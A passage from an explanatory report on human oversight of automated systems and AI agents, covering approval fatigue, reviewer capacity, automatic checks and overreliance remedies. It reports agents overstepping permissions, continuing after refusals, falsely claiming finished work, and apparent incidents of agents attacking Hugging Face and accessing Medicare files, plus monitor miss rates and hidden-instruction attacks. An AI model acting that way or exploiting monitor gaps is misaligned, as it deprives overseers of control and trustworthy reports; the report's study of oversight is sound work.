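| Driver monitoring | Noticing | The driver looks but expects the system to act |
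| Safe automatic stop | Protection if nobody responds | Stopping is dangerous, or the system does not detect the problem |
| Practice without the aid | Understanding, choosing and acting | The emergency is unlike anything practised, or leaves too little time |

Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers of the driving research have suggested that less than seven seconds' warning is too little for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that about ten seconds is adequate. At 30 metres a second, the car has to detect a problem 300 metres ahead to give ten seconds' warning. That is easy for the planned end of an automated section of road but much harder for an object hidden by another car.

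When drivers have more time to take over, they do so later but also better, so a later take-over does not mean that the extra time was wasted. In the few experiments that compared types of warning, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

Estimates of how much a take-over request shortens take-over times vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts reduced take-over times by 64.7%. On an average of 2.72 seconds, that would be a reduction of about 1.8 seconds. The two reviews also disagree about traffic, which lengthened take-over times in the first and shortened them in the second. A manufacturer should therefore measure the effect of its own warning instead of relying on a published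 figure.

In another test-track experiment, the car prompted drivers to take over before it reached a road-work zone. All of them took over well in advance and none crashed. The Volvo car gave no prompt, and a real system can't give one for an obstacle it fails to detect. Warnings work for limits that the system recognises, so drivers also need to know which limits it doesn't recognise.

Monitoring a driver's eyes and hands addresses the noticing step. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet more than a quarter still crashed. But monitoring may help identify who should not be supervising. In an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A car could withdraw the automation from drivers who show that pattern, as Tesla's update was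 meant to do for repeat offenders. How well this would work depends on how many safe drivers show the same pattern, and whether those who lose the automation then pay more attention.

If a car can stop by itself, its safety depends less on how quickly the slowest drivers respond. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and alerts the driver to take over 300 metres before an obstacle. Braking gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 112 metres to stop, so it can wait 6.25 seconds for the driver before it starts to brake. With the spread of reaction times assumed earlier, about six drivers in 1,000 would not have responded by then, and the car would stop for them. Without the automatic stop, these drivers would be the most likely to crash.

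A stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, so designers may need to make the car pull over. This requires more of the automation when it has already reached its limits. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. For most medical decision aids, stopping means that staff carry on without the software, which is safe only if they can still do the work and there are enough of them.

Practice without AI helps people stay able to take over. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. In a clinic, however, patients whose cases are done without the aid may miss its benefit. If AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 percentage points, as in the first colonoscopy trial, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it would mean missing adenomas in about 1.4 more patients per 100. Recorded cases can provide some of the practice without this risk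 to patients, but they cannot train a doctor to handle the instrument.

Practice also has to resemble the emergency. Pilots who rehearse a runaway stabiliser on its own learn the procedure, but the 737 MAX crews first had to identify the failure amid several competing alarms. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about how pilots respond, particularly when one failure sets off many alerts. It also called for cockpit tools that show pilots which action takes priority. These could shorten the diagnosis even for crews who have never practised that failure.

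## Supervising AI agents that act

An automated car does one continuous job until the driver takes over. An AI agent works through a task in many separate steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and chooses the steps itself. The person supervising it no longer makes every decision, as a user of decision support does, but still has to catch the mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from programmers because, according to the newsletter Latent Space, software engineering accounts for about half of the agent activity on Anthropic's developer platform.

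The operator can see the agent's requests for permission, its trace (a running record of its steps and reasoning) and its final summary, but can miss a mistake in any of them. A request usually shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Traces are long, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42.1% of the 115 software practitioners surveyed sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning. Summaries can be wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 41% of the 203 developers surveyed said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

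### Approving by habit

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. Claude Code users accept 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves carelessness, because most requests are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

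An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives a better measure. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one of the agent's requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

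The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous request would appear. If the testers who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest, fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the catch rate was 13.6%, so manual approval would look unreliable even if the true rate were much higher.

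People describe themselves as more careful than that. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code would not reveal that the agent had read a password or deleted a file while working. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely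 to often approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. These are all self-reports from volunteers, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

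Reviewing the finished work is no easier. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks participants could run. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

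Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that looking for longer finds more defects, because repairing a defect also takes time. Skill seems to have helped, as the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

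A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had openly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is consistent with the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which a failure prompts more checking and later successes gradually reduce it.

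### More requests than attention

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that proper review requires *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If a company's agents make 1,000 requests a day and each needs two minutes of review, the company needs 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours, of review a day. That takes nearly six reviewers if each can concentrate for six hours a day. A single reviewer could properly review 180 requests, and would have less than 22 seconds for each to get through all 1,000.

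Reviewers who run out of time tend to approve more. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. A shortage of reviewers may therefore never show up as a backlog.

Requiring two people to approve each request uses up the second person's time without giving anyone longer to read.

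| Arrangement | Requests per reviewer | Time for each request | Hours needed to allow two minutes per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 22 seconds | 33 |
| Two reviewers who divide the requests | 500 | 43 seconds | 33 |
| Two reviewers who must both approve | 1,000 | 22 seconds | 67 |

Suppose a reviewer with 43 seconds catches 40% of dangerous requests. Two reviewers with 22 seconds each would match that if each caught at least 23% and their misses were independent. Independence is hard to achieve if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the request. The students in Skitka's study missed as many events in pairs as they did alone.

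As with alarms, asking for a response more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an automatic guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The routine requests among the 500 use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. As an invented example, suppose the selective guard sends the reviewer 80% of dangerous actions, and the reviewer, with more than an hour for each request, refuses 90% of those. Together they stop 72% of dangerous actions. If the other guard sends 99% but its reviewer refuses only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop about 13%.

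*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This makes the agents wait so that reviews aren't cut short, but the organisation loses some of the speed it adopted the agents for. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them. He thinks companies will be tempted to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

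### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that hiring enough reviewers would not solve the problem if reviewing made them worse at it. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

They argue that users of agents must judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goals, and that agents take steps faster than anyone can review them. Users therefore rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Over time, users do less of the work that would teach them to judge the agent, and they lose skill, as Bainbridge predicted.

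The newest part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train AI systems and to evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may unintentionally favour confident plans that are easy to skim, and these encourage more careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for fatigue within a session than for lasting decline. The results from Anthropic's testers fit the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting decline comes partly from users' accounts of losing concentration and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, a task very different from reviewing an agent's commands.

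They respond to three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a longer plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The distinction between agents and search engines is sound, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

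Better explanations, traces and logs can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several tools, such as grouping related actions so that the user can review them together. But explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and no interface prevents fatigue in a long session, so they also recommend breaks, rotation and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. The case of the nurses who followed a risk percentage despite contrary evidence on the same screen supports their point that a better interface is not enough.

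The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers make AI systems better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that systems trained on users' preferences will learn from the same poor approvals. These replies do not answer a narrower objection, that an automatic check could take over many of the approvals people handle badly, even if the agent itself is no more trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues include such checks among their remedies, as a supplement to human review.

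### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic sees the change in users' behaviour more favourably. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's summary of its February 2026 study, describes experienced users who stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. If users had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

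Following an agent's general direction can be a sensible use of time, because the user may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. The user could easily miss this while approving one command after another. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones.

The figures have other possible explanations, though. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time of the study, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted more automation but took time to find the setting, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026). People who use a tool 750 times also differ from those who give up after ten, which may explain part of the rise.

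People also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%), while 34% had done so because of a risky or destructive command. Respondents who gave agents more freedom did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards.

Intervention suits mistakes that develop slowly. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, a programmer can stop it and restore the old version. But an agent can delete a database before the programmer has read the command, so users who switch from approving actions to intervening need some other protection against sudden, permanent damage.

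### What happens outside the approval screen

People can only approve an agent's actions or intervene if someone sees what it does. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and he could not tell whether it was still within the limits he had set.

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take an organisation to discover what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

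On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent reached the files.

In the Medicare case, better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the problem, but not the 10 to 40 days it then took to notify the government, which depended on decisions inside the company. The people responsible for the files could not use OpenAI's information to check their own records until they received it. The dates alone do not explain why either step took so long.

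### Ways to spend scarce attention

A reviewer who cannot read 1,000 requests properly can read fewer, or read them in a different form. The table applies four approaches to the company with 1,000 actions a day, assuming that ten of the actions are dangerous and that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each irreversible action, four on each group of 20 actions and two on anything else.

| Approach | What the reviewer reads | Time per day | Main weakness |
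|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only irreversible actions | 8 requests | 1 hour 20 minutes | Something has to recognise them |
| Sample | 100 actions, afterwards | 3 hours 20 minutes | The actions have already happened |
| Summarise with evidence | 50 groups of 20 actions | 3 hours 20 minutes | The summary may omit the problem |
| Stop automatically | About 13 blocked actions | 26 minutes | The check misses some dangerous actions |

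The first row relies on Anthropic's estimate, reported by Latent Space, that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. These actions are hard to identify. A command that runs a script gives little sign of what the script will delete. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but if the agent then sends the contents elsewhere, nobody can undo the disclosure. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 21% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

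Users could decide in advance which actions need approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

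| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filtered the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules decided little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Selection may explain part of that gap, since participants who wanted to forbid an action had already done so and never saw a request for it. But it cannot explain why the group that set rules blocked fewer of these actions overall. The results probably overstate how often people would approve something serious, because some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and nothing in the simulation was real.

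A random sample of 100 actions would include a single bad one only 10% of the time, as with the security alerts. Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults. If a fault caused 20 bad actions that day, the reviewer would see at least one of them 88% of the time and could then have the others reversed. Sampling and reversing actions both require a record of what the agents did, and only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

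Summaries are useful if they come with evidence that the agent did not write, such as the list of changed lines, the commands it ran and the results of tests. Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, though they may have been more careful people. Anthropic designed its automatic check to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the wrong decision. Human reviewers could similarly read the commands before the explanations. Evidence can still mislead them, since the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed every check on the screen.

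An automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers had seen, and its performance did not fall in longer sessions. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

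Simon Willison, who writes about software, accepts that the check is better than constant approval but points to the 11% of commands it let through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in web pages or files that an agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its three models with the check switched on. But the testers designed the attacks for a different Claude model, so attacks adapted to the current models might succeed more often.

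A check's effect also depends on whether it blocks an action or only refers it to a person. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every unrequested action to the user, and users still approved 46% of them. If a check caught 89% of dangerous actions and referred them to reviewers who approved the same share, it would stop only about 48%. Anthropic's check therefore never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. For other actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

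The company in the example could combine three of these approaches. Reviewing the eight irreversible actions, the 13 blocked ones and a sample of 100 would take one person about five hours a day, compared with 33 hours to read everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a reviewer with eight such requests a day would have time to read them.

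## Choosing measures against overreliance

A reviewer who gets fewer requests has more time for each one but may still accept them without thinking. Designers and employers can counter this by, for example, delaying the advice or adding a second reader. Each measure takes time or money, and some also lead people to reject correct advice.

### Forcing people to think first

Cognitive forcing can mean asking for the operator's own answer first (as in the heart-sound experiment), delaying the advice, or showing it only when the operator clicks a button. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* and produced the first strong evidence that forcing reduces overreliance.

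One study analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who were asked to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

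| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy by 41 percentage points when shown immediately, and forcing reduced this loss by 19 points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. On the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

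Forcing did not make participants more accurate overall. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the pictures, the figures imply that participants picked the right ingredient for about 72% of those pictures without forcing and 67% with it. This gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

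When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Average ratings differed little, however. Willingness to use the system frequently was 3.78 out of 5 without forcing and 3.62 with it, not a significant difference. Still, a company that chose an interface by asking users which they preferred could end up with the one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half of participants with more of this trait, forcing cut agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the share who found the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the group with more of the trait and 17 points in the other, so the two groups may have benefited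 more equally than the researchers concluded.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

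The group asked about assumptions overrelied significantly less than the group asked the "what if" question, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". These results support a weaker claim than the abstract's conclusion that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. A further analysis that adjusted for individuals and tasks gave the assumptions group lower odds of judging the work correctly. That analysis also reverses the order of the tasks by difficulty, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although the group that answered it overrelied most.

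Three forcing designs also failed to reduce bias, especially among people with a low need for cognition, in an experiment that *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes. In it, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

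Forcing people to answer before they see the AI's answer ensures that they have one of their own to compare with it, but they still have to decide which to believe. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described doing this by choice, reaching their own diagnosis before consulting a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," though interviews cannot show whether that is true.

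Forcing is most promising where operators can do the task alone, wrong advice is common or very harmful, and cases are few. With 200 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each takes 100 minutes. Any wait is too long for an alarm that requires action within seconds.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations should help the operator notice when the system reached its answer for a bad reason, but in practice people often take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. Such explanations typically highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model, but the clinician still has to read the scan to know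 whether a highlighted patch of lung is diseased.

An influential account holds that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments with 731 participants that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of their paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

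For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 2,021 takes most people several minutes. If an AI answers "43 and 47", anyone can check the answer in seconds by multiplying them. If it answers only that 2,021 is not prime, checking takes as much work as the original problem, even if the AI adds a paragraph about its reasoning.

The account also shows why a rational operator might ignore a good explanation. The $5 check in the earlier example was worth making only if the system was wrong in at least 1 case in 1,600. An explanation that cut the cost of the check to $1 would make it worthwhile if the system was wrong in at least 1 case in 8,000. If errors were rarer than that, the check would still cost more than it saved on average.

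Two experiments on partial explanations fit this account. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, each with a suggested solution. Some also saw a full explanation, some saw part of one, and some saw none. The researchers hoped that people would think harder if they had to fill in the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked better. People may have found it easier to check a complete path than to finish a partial one.

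The wording and layout of AI advice matter too. In an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Advice from a language model improved their accuracy most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because radiologists could compare each step with the scan, whereas a list mostly offers more conditions to choose from.

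That conflicts with the experiment on rare blood diseases described earlier, where showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help. The physicians worked from written cases, so they may have had less independent evidence to check the reasoning against. *Who Does What?* also cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

The most useful explanations point to something the operator can inspect, such as the line in the patient's record that gives a potassium level or the two measurements behind a claim that a tumour has grown. Designers should test explanations on wrong answers as well as right ones, because a plausible explanation of a wrong answer takes time to read and can make the answer more convincing.

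### Showing doubt or withholding advice

If a confidence figure is accurate, it can direct the operator's effort to the cases that need it. A system is calibrated if its confidence figures match how often it is right, for example 80% of the time when it shows 80%. But calibration alone is not enough. The AI in the earlier set of 1,000 cases is right 90% of the time, so it could show "90%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping the operator choose which cases to check.

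Suppose instead that the system reports 97% confidence on 800 of the cases and 62% on the other 200, and that both figures are accurate. It still makes 100 errors, but 76 of them are in the smaller group. The operator in that example made 115 errors after seeing all the advice. If the system withheld its advice on the 200 uncertain cases and the operator decided them alone with the usual 80% accuracy, the total would fall to about 96.

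Withholding the AI's advice on uncertain cases helps here, even though it removes 124 right suggestions along with the 76 wrong ones, because this operator was poor at telling them apart. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If the operator alone would be right on fewer than about two-thirds of the uncertain cases, withholding the advice would increase errors.

The experimental evidence is limited. In the meal experiment, one version of the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, and participants did no better than with explanations alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a strategy that reduces automation bias by withholding some recommendations, but they don't report how much good advice users lose as a result. In the simulated industrial process described earlier, losing the aid reduced accuracy less than wrong advice did.

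*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most favourable result. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light that rated its advice. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

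Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The abstract also gives no separate scores for cases where the advice was correct and a mistaken amber or red light could have discouraged physicians from following it.

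That omission matters because half of the advice was faulty. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, the same gain per faulty case would raise the average score by less than one point, and a one-point loss on the cases with correct advice would cancel it.

If all three models used as judges share a mistaken belief with ChatGPT, they may give its wrong advice a green light, and a physician could then accept that advice more readily than without any rating. Before showing confidence figures or withholding advice, a hospital should check on its own patients that low confidence identifies the errors, and it should repeat the check after updates. The screen should also distinguish withheld advice from an all-clear.

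### What training can change

Warnings are the cheapest form of training, but more than a quarter of Volvo's test drivers crashed despite being warned, and warnings made no clear difference to the students Skitka tested.

Longer courses have not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez reviews. Their 20 hours of training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice was wrong in half of the cases, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The physicians given flawed advice also named the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

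The faulty advice probably did more harm than the average suggests. If it affected only the three cases with errors, the loss was about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did would be nearer 40 points. This is a rough estimate, but the course clearly did not enable them to check the advice reliably.

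A lecture can also appear to work when something else caused the improvement. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose after they used it. That increase measures the chatbot's contribution, not whether the lecture helped students spot the chatbot's mistakes.

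Accuracy figures are more specific than warnings, but they describe the system's average performance, not the case in front of the operator. They can also mislead when the system changes, as the advertised 96% may have done in the heart-sound experiment. An accuracy figure for each type of case would be more useful, because operators could then check more carefully where the system is weakest.

Practice with real failures has better support, but in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, experiencing missed alarms reduced omission errors without reducing the acceptance of wrong diagnoses. A hospital that wants doctors to catch wrong diagnoses, missing alerts and sudden drops in accuracy would therefore have to let them practise with all three.

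The effect of training may also fade, as the programmers' alertness after a visible failure seemed to. Short sessions every few weeks might therefore work better than one long course, but these experiments didn't test how often people need to practise. Training should also include enough correct advice for doctors to learn when to accept it, because an exercise in which half of the advice is wrong could teach them to distrust a system that is nearly always right.

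### Changing how people work

An employer can also change the conditions under which people check the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts that spread long or risky tasks over several people, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. These measures do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Research on fatigue supports the proposals, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them.

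Repetition itself may weaken the response to alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts the more often they received them, and in which doctors responded less to repeated computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. They also warn that using software to sort alerts can reduce physicians' load by moving work to someone else. A workload limit should therefore count everyone's checking time, including that of nurses or clerks who take over the sorting.

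Rotation takes more time than it appears to, because the person who takes over has to learn what is going on. If a handover takes ten minutes and reviewers change every half hour, handovers use up a third of the time. With two-hour stints they use up about 8%, but each reviewer then works well beyond the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could keep watch on a quiet display. Mixing review with other work may take less time than changing reviewers.

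A second reader helps most when they judge the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reader's. In the experiment summarised in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, radiologists and other physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them regardless of the label, and misled the non-radiologists more. A second reader who has seen a colleague's wrong opinion is therefore likely to repeat it.

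In the thousand cases, the operator and the AI together made 115 errors. If a second person with an accuracy of 80% read every case independently, that person would disagree with them on about 269 cases and miss about 23 of their errors. If a third person, also 80% accurate, settled the disagreements, about 77 errors would remain. At five minutes a reading, the extra work would take about 106 hours, or nearly three hours for each error prevented. That might be justified for cancer screening but hardly for routine paperwork. Sending only high-stakes or low-confidence cases to the second reader would take less time.

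Accountability works only if people have the means to act on it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work on meaningful oversight according to which a clinician must not only be present but also have relevant knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A manager who holds a reviewer responsible for errors but measures only the number of approvals gives that reviewer conflicting instructions.

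Working without the aid protects the skill that all the other checks require. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided, partly so that an organisation still has people who understand the work well enough to oversee it. If they practise on recorded cases, comparing their answers with the AI's would also show where each is stronger, which helps decide which advice to withhold.

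### Matching measures to failures

| Failure | Measures with some evidence | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Forcing, explanations that are quick to check, ratings of the advice on each case | Forcing worked on meals but not on heart sounds or violence risk. One trial with 72 physicians supports the ratings |
| Unflagged problem missed | Practice with missed alarms, a second model that looks for omissions | An experiment with 24 trainees and a test on 24 written cases |
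| Decline unnoticed | Pooled outcomes broken down by group, a trial of the new version in the background | Calculations and records from several hospitals, but no trial that compares monitoring methods |
| Attack | Evidence the attacker has not falsified, digital signatures, a backup for continued use | A simulator experiment with 30 pilots for independent evidence, technical reasoning for the rest |
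| Late takeover | Earlier warnings by sound or vibration, an automatic stop | Many driving experiments on warnings, mostly in simulators, and calculations for the stop |

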